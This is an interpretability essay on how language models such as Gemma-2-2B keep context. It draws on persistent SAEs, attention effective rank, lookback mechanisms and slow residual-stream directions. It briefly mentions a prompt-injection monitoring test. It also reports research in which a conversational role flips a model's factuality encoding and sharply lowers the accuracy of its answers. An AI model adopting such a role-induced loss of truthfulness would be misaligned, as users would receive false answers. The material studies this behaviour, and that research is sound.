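Persistent SAEs give more detail because each feature has a running state, h_t = λh_(t−1) + (1 − λ)a_t, that fades at its own rate. The contribution of an activation a_t is multiplied by λ with each further token, so it halves after ln(0.5)/ln(λ) tokens. Luo and colleagues allowed λ to go up to 0.999, but the trained values were much lower for most features. The table converts some of the λ values they found in Gemma-2-2B and in Pythia, another family of open models, to half-lives in tokens.

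| λ | Half-life in tokens | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.3 | Median feature, Pythia-160M |
| 0.338 | 0.6 | Median feature, Pythia-12B |
| 0.622 | 1.5 | 95th percentile, Pythia-12B |
| 0.770 | 2.7 | A slow feature for personal growth stories, Gemma-2-2B |
| 0.918 | 8.1 | A slow feature for cosmology, Gemma-2-2B |
| 0.999 | 693 | Upper limit |

The distribution of λ in Pythia-160M hardly depended on the starting values or on whether the training sequences had 32 or 512 tokens. Across ten models, the median λ tended to rise with model size. When all features had to share one λ, it converged to about 0.04, which means almost no memory. Only a minority of features therefore have long timescales, and a single shared value hides them.

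The short half-lives also help interpret the earlier prompt-injection test, in which slow features still carried some signal about a malicious instruction hundreds of tokens later. At λ = 0.918, the running state retains about one part in ten trillion of an activation after 350 tokens, and even at λ = 0.99 it retains only 3%. Unless a few features had a λ very close to the upper limit, the signal at that distance came mostly from new activations of the same features. In that case, the monitoring model's own vectors must still have pointed along those directions, either because the model retained information about the instruction or because the later text referred to it.

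A feature's signal seems to last much longer in the language model's own activations than these half-lives. Luo and colleagues measured the elevation along the directions of standard SAE features and found that it fell with the number of tokens τ roughly as τ^(−0.32) in natural documents, compared with about τ^(−0.9) in stitched text. According to these fits, 14% of the elevation present after one token remains after 512 tokens in natural text, but less than 1% remains in stitched text. An exponential with a single λ cannot reproduce such a slow decline, which suggests that information persists over a wide range of timescales.

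The typical feature shows the effect, but this is weaker evidence for many persistent dimensions than it seems. Thousands of persistent features are compatible with a few dozen persistent dimensions, because the SAE has 16,384 features in a space of 2,304 dimensions and their directions must overlap. If the subject of a text shifted the residual stream within a single 31-dimensional subspace, every feature whose direction has a component in that subspace could show a lasting elevation.

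### Features that track the subject

Luo and colleagues varied the share of the dictionary available to the linear probe in their test on spliced exam questions, to find out how many features are needed to tell what a text is about. The table shows the probe's AUC on Gemma-2-2B, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

| Features available to the probe | 82 (0.5%) | 164 (1%) | 1,638 (10%) | All 16,384 |
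|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE, random order | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Standard SAE, random order | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Standard SAE averaged over time with λ = 0.9, random order | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

The row for the slowest features gives the most support to compact storage. The slowest 82 did nearly as well as all 16,384, even though they were selected without subject labels. The last row gives more support to the opposing view. Averaging every feature of a standard SAE over time did better than any set of features in the Persistent SAE, so slow features don't contain all the information about the subject in the activations. However, the two SAEs have different dictionaries, and the averaged one reconstructs the activations poorly, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much information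 lies elsewhere.

The slowest 1% of the dictionary's features amounts to 164 features, more than five times the 31 slow directions. These features may span up to 164 dimensions, and the 1% cut-off is arbitrary. As Luo and colleagues added faster features, the separation between subjects in their plots gradually became less clear, with no sharp boundary around a slow set.

A supporter of compact storage can reply that features are not independent dimensions. Luo and colleagues found groups of features that become active together on the same topic, such as sports or clinical studies. When they followed a text with a new document on the same subject, the features that usually accompany an active feature were more active than when the subject changed, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. If the 164 slow features formed groups of six that rose and fell exactly together, they would vary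 along only about 27 dimensions. Real groups are looser, so the true number is probably between 27 and 164. Measuring it would require the covariance of the slow features over many texts.

The probe can't show how many directions the model uses for context, because it distinguishes only five subjects and a linear classifier for five classes reads at most five directions. A test with hundreds of subjects, authors and formats would show whether the number of slow features a probe needs keeps growing as classes are added.

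Temporal SAEs, an earlier method by Bhalla and colleagues, illustrate how much such counts depend on the tool. The method assigns a fixed share of features to a high-level group before training, then encourages those features to have similar activations at neighbouring tokens. In the version that Luo and colleagues trained, this group had 20% of the dictionary, or about 3,277 features. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has fewer dimensions than that, so the group could span the whole space. The group's features did not clearly persist longer than the low-level ones, and they separated subjects less well than the slow states of the Persistent SAE. On one sequence with four subjects, the average similarity between tokens was 0.14 higher within a subject than across subjects, compared with 0.57 higher for the slow states.

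Much of that advantage comes from averaging over time. When Luo and colleagues used the same slow features' activations at single tokens, without the running state, the difference fell to 0.03. These activations were also less smooth from token to token than those of ordinary SAEs. A feature that is active at one token in ten can have a slowly changing average even though its value changes abruptly between tokens. The result may partly reflect the SAE's limits, since it describes each token with only about 20 features and may drop a weak but steady signal about the subject. Either way, the number of slow features in an SAE doesn't measure the number of slow dimensions in the residual stream.

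### What attention adds to the residual stream

A different way to estimate the space available for context is to examine the outputs of attention, because all information about earlier tokens has to pass through them. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured these outputs in GPT-2 and in models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 families. They used the effective rank, which depends on how evenly the singular values σ_i of a set of activations are distributed. With p_i = σ_i / Σσ_j, the effective rank is

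exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The effective rank equals the full number of dimensions if all singular values are equal. The attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream and the feed-forward outputs.

A share of 60% is high if the question is whether context stays in a small subspace, although Wang and colleagues describe it as surprisingly low. If the share carries over to Gemma-2-2B, that model's attention outputs have an effective rank of roughly 1,380, about 45 times the number of slow directions (31). Attention can therefore write context into far more than a few dozen dimensions.

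Effective rank does not measure how many directions the model needs, so Wang and colleagues also measured prediction performance. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they removed the attention output and then restored its components, starting with the largest. Restoring 39.1% of the dimensions recovered over 99% of the lost performance. The same share of Gemma-2-2B's width would be about 900 dimensions.

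The figures of 1,380 and 900 don't estimate how many dimensions carry persistent information, because attention also brings in the previous word, the subject of the current verb and many other details that matter for only one or two tokens, and because each token can attend to itself. Each figure also covers only one layer. The residual stream at layer 12 contains the attention outputs of all the layers below, which may occupy different subspaces, so the total could be larger than for any single layer. The measurements therefore show that attention has room for many persistent dimensions, but not that it uses them.

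A high effective rank does not rule out compact storage either, because the measure gives little weight to differences between strong and weak directions. Suppose that 31 of 2,304 directions have a singular value of 8 and the rest have a singular value of 1. The effective rank is about 2,055, or 89% of the dimensions, which is close to what Wang and colleagues found for residual streams. Yet the 31 directions account for 47% of the variance, because variance depends on the square of the singular values. A model could thus have a small set of dominant slow directions even if its effective rank is close to the total number of dimensions.

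### Maps that exist in only one text

The arguments so far assume that each attribute has a fixed direction, even if there are many directions. But some structures exist only in the text at hand, so a model can't have learned a direction for each one in training. Using Gemma-2-2B, Lubana and colleagues repeated an experiment introduced by Park and colleagues. They placed nine unrelated words, such as "apple" and "car", on a three-by-three grid and gave the model a random walk over it, so each word in the sequence was a grid neighbour of the one before. After enough of the sequence, the model began to predict grid neighbours, and two PCA axes of its activations arranged the nine words in the shape of the grid.

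The grid's layout stays the same for the whole text, but the current position on it changes with every word, so the model has to combine fixed information with information it keeps updating. Two axes are enough to show the result, but this is limited support for compact storage because Lubana and colleagues fitted the axes to the activations for this grid, choosing the pair of neighbouring PCA axes that showed it best. A different set of words might produce the same shape in another plane.

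The plane would depend on the words if attention simply mixed some of the previous word's vector into the current one. The average vector for "apple" would then contain parts of the vectors of all its neighbours on the grid. Words that share neighbours would become more alike, and PCA could recover the grid from these similarities. The plane would lie in the space spanned by the nine word vectors and would change when a text used other words, so a subspace fitted to the first grid would miss the second one.

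The same mechanism would also weaken the evidence that the model stores a map. Consecutive words are neighbours on the grid by construction, so a model that only mixed in the previous word could produce the shape in the PCA plot without keeping any long-term record of the layout. The plot alone therefore does not show that the model uses the grid.

To test this, Lubana and colleagues replaced the representation of the last word with that of another node and checked whether the model then predicted that node's neighbours. The replacement worked for four of the nine nodes when they used the predictable part of their decomposition, and had essentially no effect when they used the codes of standard SAEs. This is some causal evidence that the context-dependent part of the activation matters for prediction, but the edit failed for most nodes. The model may represent position on the grid partly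 outside the chosen plane, or it may also look up what followed earlier occurrences of a word.

Comparing the planes Gemma-2-2B uses for different grids would help determine the size of the persistent subspace. If the model used one general-purpose plane for every grid and changed only the words' positions in it, a fixed subspace would be enough. If each set of words had its own plane, many texts together would fill many dimensions, even though each text needed only two.

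### When context changes the encoding

Context can also change what a fixed direction means. In Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, for example, answers swapped sides along the factuality direction. Their other experiments help explain why. They began with a simple case in Gemma 3. After fitting a factuality direction, they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. Factual and nonfactual answers then changed places along the direction, and the model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%.

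This direction might have tracked only which answer the model expected to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new direction to questions with and without the opposite-day instruction, so that it had to separate true from false answers in both cases. When they used this more robust direction for the replayed conversations, the answers still moved from one side of it to the other.

The model's behaviour changed along with the encoding. In the conversation about consciousness, its accuracy on questions about that topic fell from 86% to 36%, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

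The effect seems to depend on the role the model plays. When Lampinen and colleagues had the model process an argument between two AI systems about whether they were conscious, the answers switched sides repeatedly as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories clearly presented as fiction had a much smaller effect than conversations. The effect was also weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. In the largest model, it appeared about a third of the way through the layers, as soon as a probe could reliably read factuality, and stayed fairly constant in later layers.

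A small formula shows why this matters for finding persistent information. Let v be +1 for a factual answer and −1 for a non-factual one, and let r be +1 at the start of the conversation and −1 once the model has taken on its new role. The value along the direction u is then roughly

u · x_t = m v r

where m is the strength of the signal. Here r is the persistent information, while v depends on the current answer. If half the answers are factual, the average value along u is zero both before and after the change of role. Someone looking for directions whose values shift slowly would find nothing along u, although the conversation has completely reversed how the model encodes answers there.

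The linear model x_t = As_t + e_t has no term for this effect, because it adds context to the information about the current token, whereas here context multiplies part of that information. Projecting out u would remove the encoded answer but not necessarily the role, which the transformer must represent elsewhere to reverse the answers.

The role itself might still need few dimensions, since a single variable could reverse the encoding of many different answers. But that variable can't act on all answers alike, because generic questions kept their original sides. The model must therefore combine the role with the topic of the question. It might use one variable for the role and another for whether the question is relevant to it, which would fit easily into a small subspace. Or it might keep a separate variable for each claim that the conversation has changed, which would take more dimensions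 with every new topic.

Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and measured the activations after the answer had appeared in the text. Their probes therefore don't show that the model uses this direction to choose its answers, and asking the question may have influenced the role. In separate experiments, they pushed activations along a direction before the model answered. In some conversations, the same push changed the model's behaviour in opposite ways at different points. An intervention that works at the start of a text may therefore fail later, even if the direction has not moved.

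The experiments also do not show where the role is stored. It could be in dimensions of the current token's vector that the factuality probe does not read, or it could remain in the earlier turns of the conversation, where attention can retrieve it for each new answer.

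## The case that context stays at earlier tokens and is fetched when needed

Most context, not just a model's role in a conversation, may stay at earlier tokens until attention fetches it. *the residual stream has a geometry of time 1*, the mid-2026 forum post that reported the 31 slow directions, describes the model as tracking state from token to token within a layer, which no transformer can literally do.

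### The relay limit

Attention reads from the layer below, so the layer-12 vector at token 500 can affect token 501 only from layer 13 upwards. If a model copies a value from each token to the next, each copy takes one layer. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so a value that starts in the embedding of token 500 can reach token 512 at most by layer 12, and token 526 at most by the top layer.

The limit is on the number of attention steps, not the distance, because a head at any later position can read the original token directly. Steps can also double in length from layer to layer. If each vector first combines with the one before it, then with the vector two tokens back, then four, it can summarize 2¹² = 4,096 tokens by layer 12. A transformer could calculate a running total this way, but it would work out the totals at tokens 500 and 501 separately, from largely the same inputs, instead of deriving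 the second from the first.

A model that generates text has another route, since each token it writes becomes its next input. A result from the top layer can re-enter at the bottom, so a model that writes out a running count can keep updating it indefinitely. But this route carries only the chosen token, which is at most 18 bits per step with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, as in Gemma-2-2B. A model that only reads a given text can't use this route.

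A value that changes slowly along the text may thus be one that the model recomputes at every token. Suppose a head gives equal weight to the last W tokens, and each token contributes an independent random number. Two outputs that are n tokens apart share W − n of their W inputs, so their correlation is

1 − n/W

With W = 100, outputs 25 tokens apart have a correlation of 0.75, even though the input numbers are unrelated to one another and the head computes each output from scratch.

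The forum post reports that the slow directions lie unusually close to the subspaces that attention writes to. It suggests that attention may write or maintain the slow state, but notes that the overlap doesn't prove this. Repeated fetching from earlier tokens would produce the same overlap.

The two accounts still differ on whether the model needs the original tokens later on. If it has condensed the first page of a text into a small summary, later heads can read that summary from a recent token, and the first page's entries could be removed from the cache without much harm. Removing them would do more damage if context stays where it arose. The cache-trimming experiment by Oren and colleagues had mixed results, since predicting books required far fewer entries than answering detailed questions.

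### What a small state can hold

As a rough estimate, a compact summary in the 31 slow directions could hold 31 × 8 = 248 bits if each direction can take 2⁸ = 256 distinguishable values. If each token of ordinary text contains about 3 bits that a good model could not have predicted from the tokens before it, a text of 1,000 tokens contains about 3,000 such bits, roughly twelve times what the summary could hold.

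Picking one topic from a list of 1,000 takes 10 bits, so 248 bits can record the topic and more than twenty other attributes of that size, or the exact wording of only about 80 tokens.

Higher precision would not help much, because 16 bits per direction gives only 496 bits in total. Using several layers might help more, because if each of the 26 layers kept different information in its own 31 directions, the total would be 6,448 bits, enough for the whole text. However, each layer adds its output to the vector from the layer below, so neighbouring layers probably contain much of the same information.

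Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit of this kind for all models that read text through a fixed-size state. The model reads a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of D and must then repeat it. Once it has finished reading, everything it writes depends on its state alone. If the state can take |S| different values, the model can produce at most |S| different strings, while D^L strings are equally likely. The probability of a perfect copy is therefore at most

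|S| / D^L

For a state of 248 bits and an alphabet of 26 letters, this probability falls below one half at 53 letters. At 60 letters it is less than one in ten billion.

The theorem doesn't limit transformers, whose cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies very long strings. At each position, the first layer encodes the last n tokens. The second layer finds where the same n tokens occurred in the input and outputs the token that came next. This fails only if the input contains the same sequence of n tokens twice. For a random string of L tokens drawn from a vocabulary of D, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/Dⁿ. With 300 letters from a 26-letter alphabet and n = 5, this bound is about 0.8%.

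A transformer trained to copy seems to have learned nearly the same procedure. Its accuracy hardly changed when the strings contained repeated sequences of up to four tokens, but dropped when the repeats were five tokens or longer.

Jelassi and colleagues also compared pretrained Pythia transformers with Mamba models, which have a fixed-size state, trained on the same corpus. Each model was given a list of names and phone numbers and had to output the number for one name. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba model (2.8 billion). The theorem alone cannot explain this result, because the larger Mamba models had enough bits in their states to store the text. They attribute the difference to the transformer architecture, which makes copying from the context easier to learn.

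### How much fits into one vector

The capacity argument counts against a 31-dimensional store of the whole text, but much less against a store that uses the full residual vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a separate vector for each text and placed it in front of the text, where a token's embedding would go. They left the language model unchanged and adjusted only this vector, by gradient descent, until the model predicted the text that followed.

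Llama-3.1-8B recovered 1,568 tokens of a book from a single vector with at least 99% accuracy. The model saw the correct preceding tokens at each step, so the vector had to supply only what the model could not have guessed from them. Results were almost the same for old books and for fan fiction from after the models' release, so memorized training text is an unlikely explanation. For random words, where guessing helps very little, the limit was 792 tokens.

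The information gain in the table is how much the vector reduces the total uncertainty about a book text. The last column is this gain divided by the number of dimensions.

| Model | Dimensions | Tokens of book text | Tokens of random words | Information gain, bits | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 396 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 793 | 0.39 |
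| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 1.19 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain is 3.1 bits per token of book text, close to the 3 bits assumed above. The assumption of 8 bits per direction looks generous. At 1.19 bits per dimension, 31 dimensions would hold about 37 bits, though slow directions could well hold more than average.

The special vector stays at the start of the sequence, and attention fetches from it whenever the model predicts another token. The experiment therefore shows how much a single earlier position can store for later retrieval, which fits the retrieval view at least as well as the opposing view. It doesn't show that the current token's vector normally contains the last thousand tokens. Gradient descent found these vectors by a long search with the whole text available, while a model that reads a text has one pass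 and doesn't know what comes next. Kuratov and colleagues point out that trained encoders, which do compress a text in one pass, usually fit about ten tokens into each vector before they start to lose information.

### Addresses and lookbacks

The copying transformer finds what to copy by matching exact words, but most questions about a text use different words from the passage that answers them. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct handles such questions. In one of the paper's stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model must say what Bob believes the bottle contains.

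In their account, the model first gives each character, container and drink an ordering identifier, a small code for whether it came first or second among its kind. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first container and beer the first drink. At the token "beer", the model stores copies of the identifiers for Bob and the bottle next to the identifier for beer. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their identifiers to the final token of the prompt. An attention head there matches them to the copies stored at the earlier token "beer" and fetches the code for "first drink". Another head then uses this code to find the first drink and fetch the word itself.

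Prakash and colleagues call each of these two steps a lookback. The copy at the earlier token serves as an address, and the copy at the final token serves as a pointer to it. They used interventions to locate the stages in the following layers, out of 80.

| Layers | Token | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and containers in the story | Their ordering identifiers |
| 33–38 | Drinks in the story | Identifiers of the character, the container and the drink |
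| 34–52 | End of the prompt | Identifier of the drink that answers the question |
| From 56 | End of the prompt | The answer |

The best evidence comes from an experiment with pairs of stories. In the original story, the correct answer was "coffee", the second drink. The other story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used different drinks, so its correct answer was "tea", the first drink. The researchers ran the model on both stories and replaced the final token's vector in the original run with the one from the other run. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

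If the vector had already contained the word "tea", the model would have answered "tea". The answer "beer" makes sense if the vector contained only the code for "first drink", which the model then used to look up the first drink in the original story. So until about layer 52, the content was still at the earlier token, and the final token had little more than its address.

A further experiment added statements about whether one character could see the other. Replacing the vectors of this statement was enough to change the answer up to layer 23, and replacing those of the question was enough after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither replacement had an effect on its own, but replacing both did. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to the address being at the statement and the pointer at the question, so that changing only one leaves a pointer that matches no address. An experimenter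 who searched one token at a time would have missed the information in these layers.

Lookbacks give a reason for leaving content at earlier tokens. The model processes the story before the question, so it would have to carry forward the answers to every possible question, which would take up a lot of space. Storing an address next to each fact takes little space. The addresses are also compact, since the interventions worked as well when the researchers replaced only a chosen subspace of each vector. They describe these subspaces as low-rank. Their method selected from at most 500 directions in a space of 8,192, so each subspace has at most 500 dimensions.

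The evidence covers stories with two characters and two containers, and only cases that the model answered correctly. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in a second set of stories with more natural wording. They chose models with at least 14 billion parameters because most smaller ones did poorly on the task, so Gemma-2-2B may handle it differently or not at all. The experiments also concern facts that matter only when someone asks about them. They don't show how a model keeps track of a text's language or topic, which influences nearly every prediction.

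### Punctuation as storage

A model could gather the content of a sentence at its full stop and later read it from there, instead of from the tokens where it first appeared. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the preceding text they could recover from a single token's vectors. They combined the token's vectors from all layers into one and trained a copy of the language model to reconstruct the earlier text from it. A lower reconstruction error means that the token's vectors contain more context.

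In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" gave the lowest errors, and nouns gave some of the highest. This may be because a comma has little meaning of its own, which leaves more of its vector free for context.

They also deleted such tokens from the input. On BABILong, a test that hides relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 38.8% to 35.9% without punctuation and to 33.1% without common function words. Removing only the articles made no difference. Accuracy fell to 36.0% even when GPT-4o deleted only what it classified as safe to delete.

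These deletions are weak evidence about storage. A text without commas or function words is harder to parse and unlike the text the model learned from, so accuracy could fall even if punctuation stored nothing. Changing the activations and leaving the text alone is more informative. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*. They trained three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, then set the vectors of some tokens to zero, one layer at a time. Punctuation counts as sufficient if the model still answers well when all vectors except those of full stops and question marks are set to zero, and as necessary if the model fails when only those punctuation vectors are set to zero.

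| Model | Layers in which punctuation was both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek (1.3 billion) | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | None |

Even the result for GPT-2 has a simpler explanation. In its last five layers, the question mark was sufficient without the full stops. These prompts end with the question mark, so by those layers it may simply contain the answer.

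Full stops seem to play a part in the earlier layers of two models. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector of a prompt's first full stop with one from a different prompt, then asked about the sentence before the full stop in that other prompt. In the DeepSeek model, the answers matched that sentence about 60% of the time when the vector was replaced in layer 4, compared with about 20% in other layers. The effect on GPT-2 was also strongest in layer 4. In Gemma, the replacement had almost no effect.

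Some models therefore collect context at punctuation, but this is probably not a general storage mechanism. A search for slow directions could easily miss it, because a summary that is present at only one token in fifteen doesn't vary slowly along the text, even if the model relies on it for many pages.

### How many dimensions the cache needs

If context stays at earlier tokens, the relevant number of dimensions is the number the model can read from each token. Each layer of Gemma-2-2B stores 1,024 numbers for a token's keys and 1,024 for its values, so one layer can fetch at most a 1,024-dimensional part of an earlier token's vector.

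The Chinese company DeepSeek lowered this limit considerably with multi-head latent attention, which it introduced in its model DeepSeek-V2 in 2024. Each layer first compresses a token's 5,120-dimensional vector x to a latent vector c of only 512 numbers:

c = W_down x

The model then uses fixed matrices to compute the values and most of each key for all 128 attention heads from c. The rest of each key, which encodes position, consists of 64 numbers shared by all heads. DeepSeek-V2 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, whereas ordinary attention with the same number and size of heads would store 32,768.

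A capable model can work with this restriction, so one layer doesn't need to read more than 512 dimensions of content from any one earlier token. This is only weak evidence about the dimension of context as a whole, because each of the model's 60 layers has its own compression matrix and may read a different 512-dimensional part. The cache also keeps a separate latent vector for every token, so it can hold a lot of context even if each layer reads little from each token. For a text of 1,000 tokens, it contains about 35 million numbers.

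The width of the cache also doesn't determine how many dimensions of the current token's vector carry context. A head could fetch a different 512-dimensional vector at every token, none of which persists, or it could fetch the same single number a thousand times, producing one direction whose value changes very slowly. The high effective rank of attention outputs is ambiguous for the same reason.

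It also matters whether the keys or the values are low-rank. Keys only have to help attention find the right token. Telling 1,000 tokens apart takes about 10 bits, so low-dimensional keys would be unsurprising even if the values were rich in content. The ordering identifiers in Llama-3-70B are an example of low-dimensional information used to locate tokens.

Researchers can also shrink the cache by keeping entries for fewer tokens. Kuratov and colleagues cite KV-Distill, which reduces the cache up to a hundredfold with negligible loss in question answering, provided the model receives extra training to use the smaller cache. Much of a normal cache must therefore be redundant for those questions. But even a cache a hundred times smaller still grows with the text, unlike a state of 31 numbers.

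### A summary alongside retrieval

Nearly all of this evidence is compatible with compact storage, because a small running summary can exist alongside retrieval. Retrieval may even require such a summary. A head can fetch the right passage only if the current token's vector contains a suitable query, and a model can form better queries with some record of the topic and the speaker than with the current word alone.

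An experiment by Jelassi and colleagues suggests that a small state is enough when the input shows in advance what the model will need, so a model might carry that information forward and fetch the rest from earlier tokens. In one version of a lookup task, models read a random string, then a short sequence from it, and had to give what came next in the string. Models with a fixed-size state did poorly on strings much longer than those in training. When the short sequence came first, the same models handled longer strings perfectly, because they could store the sequence, scan the string for it and ignore the rest.

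Language, register and subject matter fit this description, since they affect almost every later token. According to the forum post, the slow directions in Gemma-2-2B mostly track such properties. A phone number is different, because there is no way to predict whether anyone will ask for it.

The summary could also contribute more to ordinary prediction than its size suggests. If knowing the topic saves 0.1 bits per token, it saves 100 bits over 1,000 tokens. Looking up a ten-digit phone number saves at most 33 bits, and only if the number comes up again. In the comparison of pretrained models, Mamba predicted ordinary text slightly better than Pythia models of similar size, even though it was much worse at looking up phone numbers. This result fits the reasoning only loosely, since Mamba's state is far larger than 31 numbers.

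This reply makes the compact hypothesis easier to defend but also narrows it. A phone number that stays at its own tokens until someone asks for it is not persistent information, because an observer can't read it from the tokens in between. A 31-dimensional subspace could therefore contain nearly all the persistent information in a layer and still hold only a small fraction of the context the model can use.

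## Whether slow variation measures stored context

The claim that 31 directions in Gemma-2-2B contain most of a layer's persistent information assumes that slowly varying directions carry context and quickly varying ones carry little. To measure how slowly a direction varies, the experimenter who wrote the forum post took its value at every token, subtracted the document's average, and calculated the autocorrelation within the document. The direction's timescale is the number of tokens after which this autocorrelation, averaged over documents, falls below a fixed threshold. Small calculations show that a short timescale is poor evidence that a direction carries no context. A long timescale is better evidence that it does carry context, but it can have other causes.

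### What subtracting the mean removes

Suppose a direction has the value +10 throughout French texts and −10 throughout English ones, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 at each token. A linear probe could identify the language from any single token. Let c be the constant value in one document and n_t the noise at token t, with average n̄. Subtracting the document's mean gives

(c + n_t) − (c + n̄) = n_t − n̄

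The language has disappeared. The remaining noise has an autocorrelation of about zero, so the direction's timescale is one token, the lowest possible value.

Subtracting the mean is still useful. Without this step, a direction that merely detects digits would seem to store context over long spans of text, because its average is higher in financial reports than in poems.

The subtraction leaves only change within a text. If a text of 1,024 tokens, the length used in the experiment, switches from English to French halfway through, the autocorrelation along the language direction stays above 1/e (about 0.37), a common threshold, for more than 200 tokens. The same direction therefore has a timescale of one token in texts that stay in one language and hundreds of tokens in texts that switch.

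Document constants can still cause some slow variation, because a model needs some text to infer them. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) examines sequences that each have one hidden task. The task and the current token together account for almost all the variance in the activations late in the sequence, but less of it earlier, while the model is still inferring the task. Subtracting the sequence's mean activation would remove most of the task's contribution and leave the current token's, which changes quickly. The main slow signal left would be the model's shift from initial uncertainty about the task to a settled estimate.

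Whether this signal makes the direction count as slow depends on how strongly the model encodes the constant. Suppose the value along the language direction starts at 0 and jumps to 10 after 5% of the text. The jump contributes a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75, compared with 1 for the noise, so the direction counts as slow. If the value instead settles at +2 for one language and −2 for the other, the jump contributes only 16% of the variance and the timescale is one token. A probe could still identify the language from a single later token with 98% accuracy.

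### Position and document averages

The averages that the experimenter subtracted contain a good deal of context in other models. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the activation at position t of text c into four parts:

h_(c,t) = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_(c,t)

Here μ is the average over all texts and positions. The position vector pos_t is the difference between μ and the average at position t, and the context vector ctx_c is the difference between μ and the average of text c. The last term is the remainder. By construction, the position vectors average to zero over positions, and the remainders average to zero within each text. The mean of text c is therefore exactly μ + ctx_c, and subtracting it leaves

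pos_t + resid_(c,t)

The timescale measure thus excludes the whole context vector and includes the whole position vector.

Song and Zhong found that context vectors cluster by document and topic. The position vectors trace a smooth curve, often a spiral, in roughly ten dimensions. The table gives averages over each model's layers. Similarity and overlap are cosines, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

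| Model and text | Dimensions of position vectors (estimate) | Relative size of position vectors | Context similarity within clusters | Context similarity between clusters | Overlap of position and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, web pages | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM, web pages | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2, web pages | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
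| Llama 2, Wikipedia | 8.7 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2, code | 8.7 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

In GPT-2, position and context are nearly perpendicular. In Llama 2 they overlap more, at two to three times the 0.1 that Song and Zhong give as a random baseline. On Wikipedia text, Llama 2's context vectors are also almost as similar between clusters as within them. Llama 2's results are probably a better guide to Gemma-2-2B than GPT-2's, because Llama 2 and Gemma-2-2B both encode position by rotating queries and keys, while GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding.

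A smooth effect of token position varies slowly from token to token, but it is the same in every text regardless of content. For example, a wave that completes one cycle in 1,024 tokens has an autocorrelation of about cos(2πk/1,024) at a lag of k tokens, which stays above 0.37 for nearly 200 tokens.

Position could explain some of the slow variation even though the position vectors in Llama 2 are small. The experimenter's fitting method selected directions whose values predict their own later values well relative to their total variance, so even a weak position effect can stand out in a direction where little else varies. If Gemma-2-2B resembles the models in the table, position could account for up to about ten of the 31 slow directions. The slowest has a timescale of 492 tokens, almost half the length of a document, which could reflect a gradual trend from the beginning to the end of every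 text. Subtracting the average at each position, as well as the average of each document, would remove such trends.

Other slow directions could reflect real changes of context within a text, which would appear in the remainder. Song and Zhong studied the remainder less closely, but they report that it is not negligible and includes information about individual tokens.

### Whether each sequence was one web page

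The experiment used 5,000 sequences of exactly 1,024 tokens from C4, a large collection of web pages. Many C4 pages are shorter than that, so the experimenter may have selected long pages and cut them to length, or joined shorter pages together, which is common when preparing text for language models. The forum post calls the sequences documents and sometimes pages, which suggests that each came from a single page, but the published method doesn't specify this.

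The meaning of the slow directions depends on whether the sequences join separate web pages. If they do, each join acts like the switch from English to French, and properties that are constant within each page vary slowly across the sequence. The 31 directions would then largely describe how web pages differ. If each sequence is a single page, the directions describe how parts of a page differ, and the measure largely leaves out whatever stays constant on the page.

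Going by the labels that the forum post gives them, the slow directions mostly seem to track register, subject area, formatting and source templates, which one would expect to stay fairly constant on a page. Subtracting the mean should have removed much of that. Some may have remained because the sequences contained joins between pages, or because these properties vary within pages, for instance where an article gives way to reader comments and a privacy notice. In documents where a random combination of the slow directions reached high values for at least eight tokens in a row, it did so in about four separate stretches on average. This fits variation within pages, but noise could also have interrupted one long stretch.

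### How noise shortens a timescale

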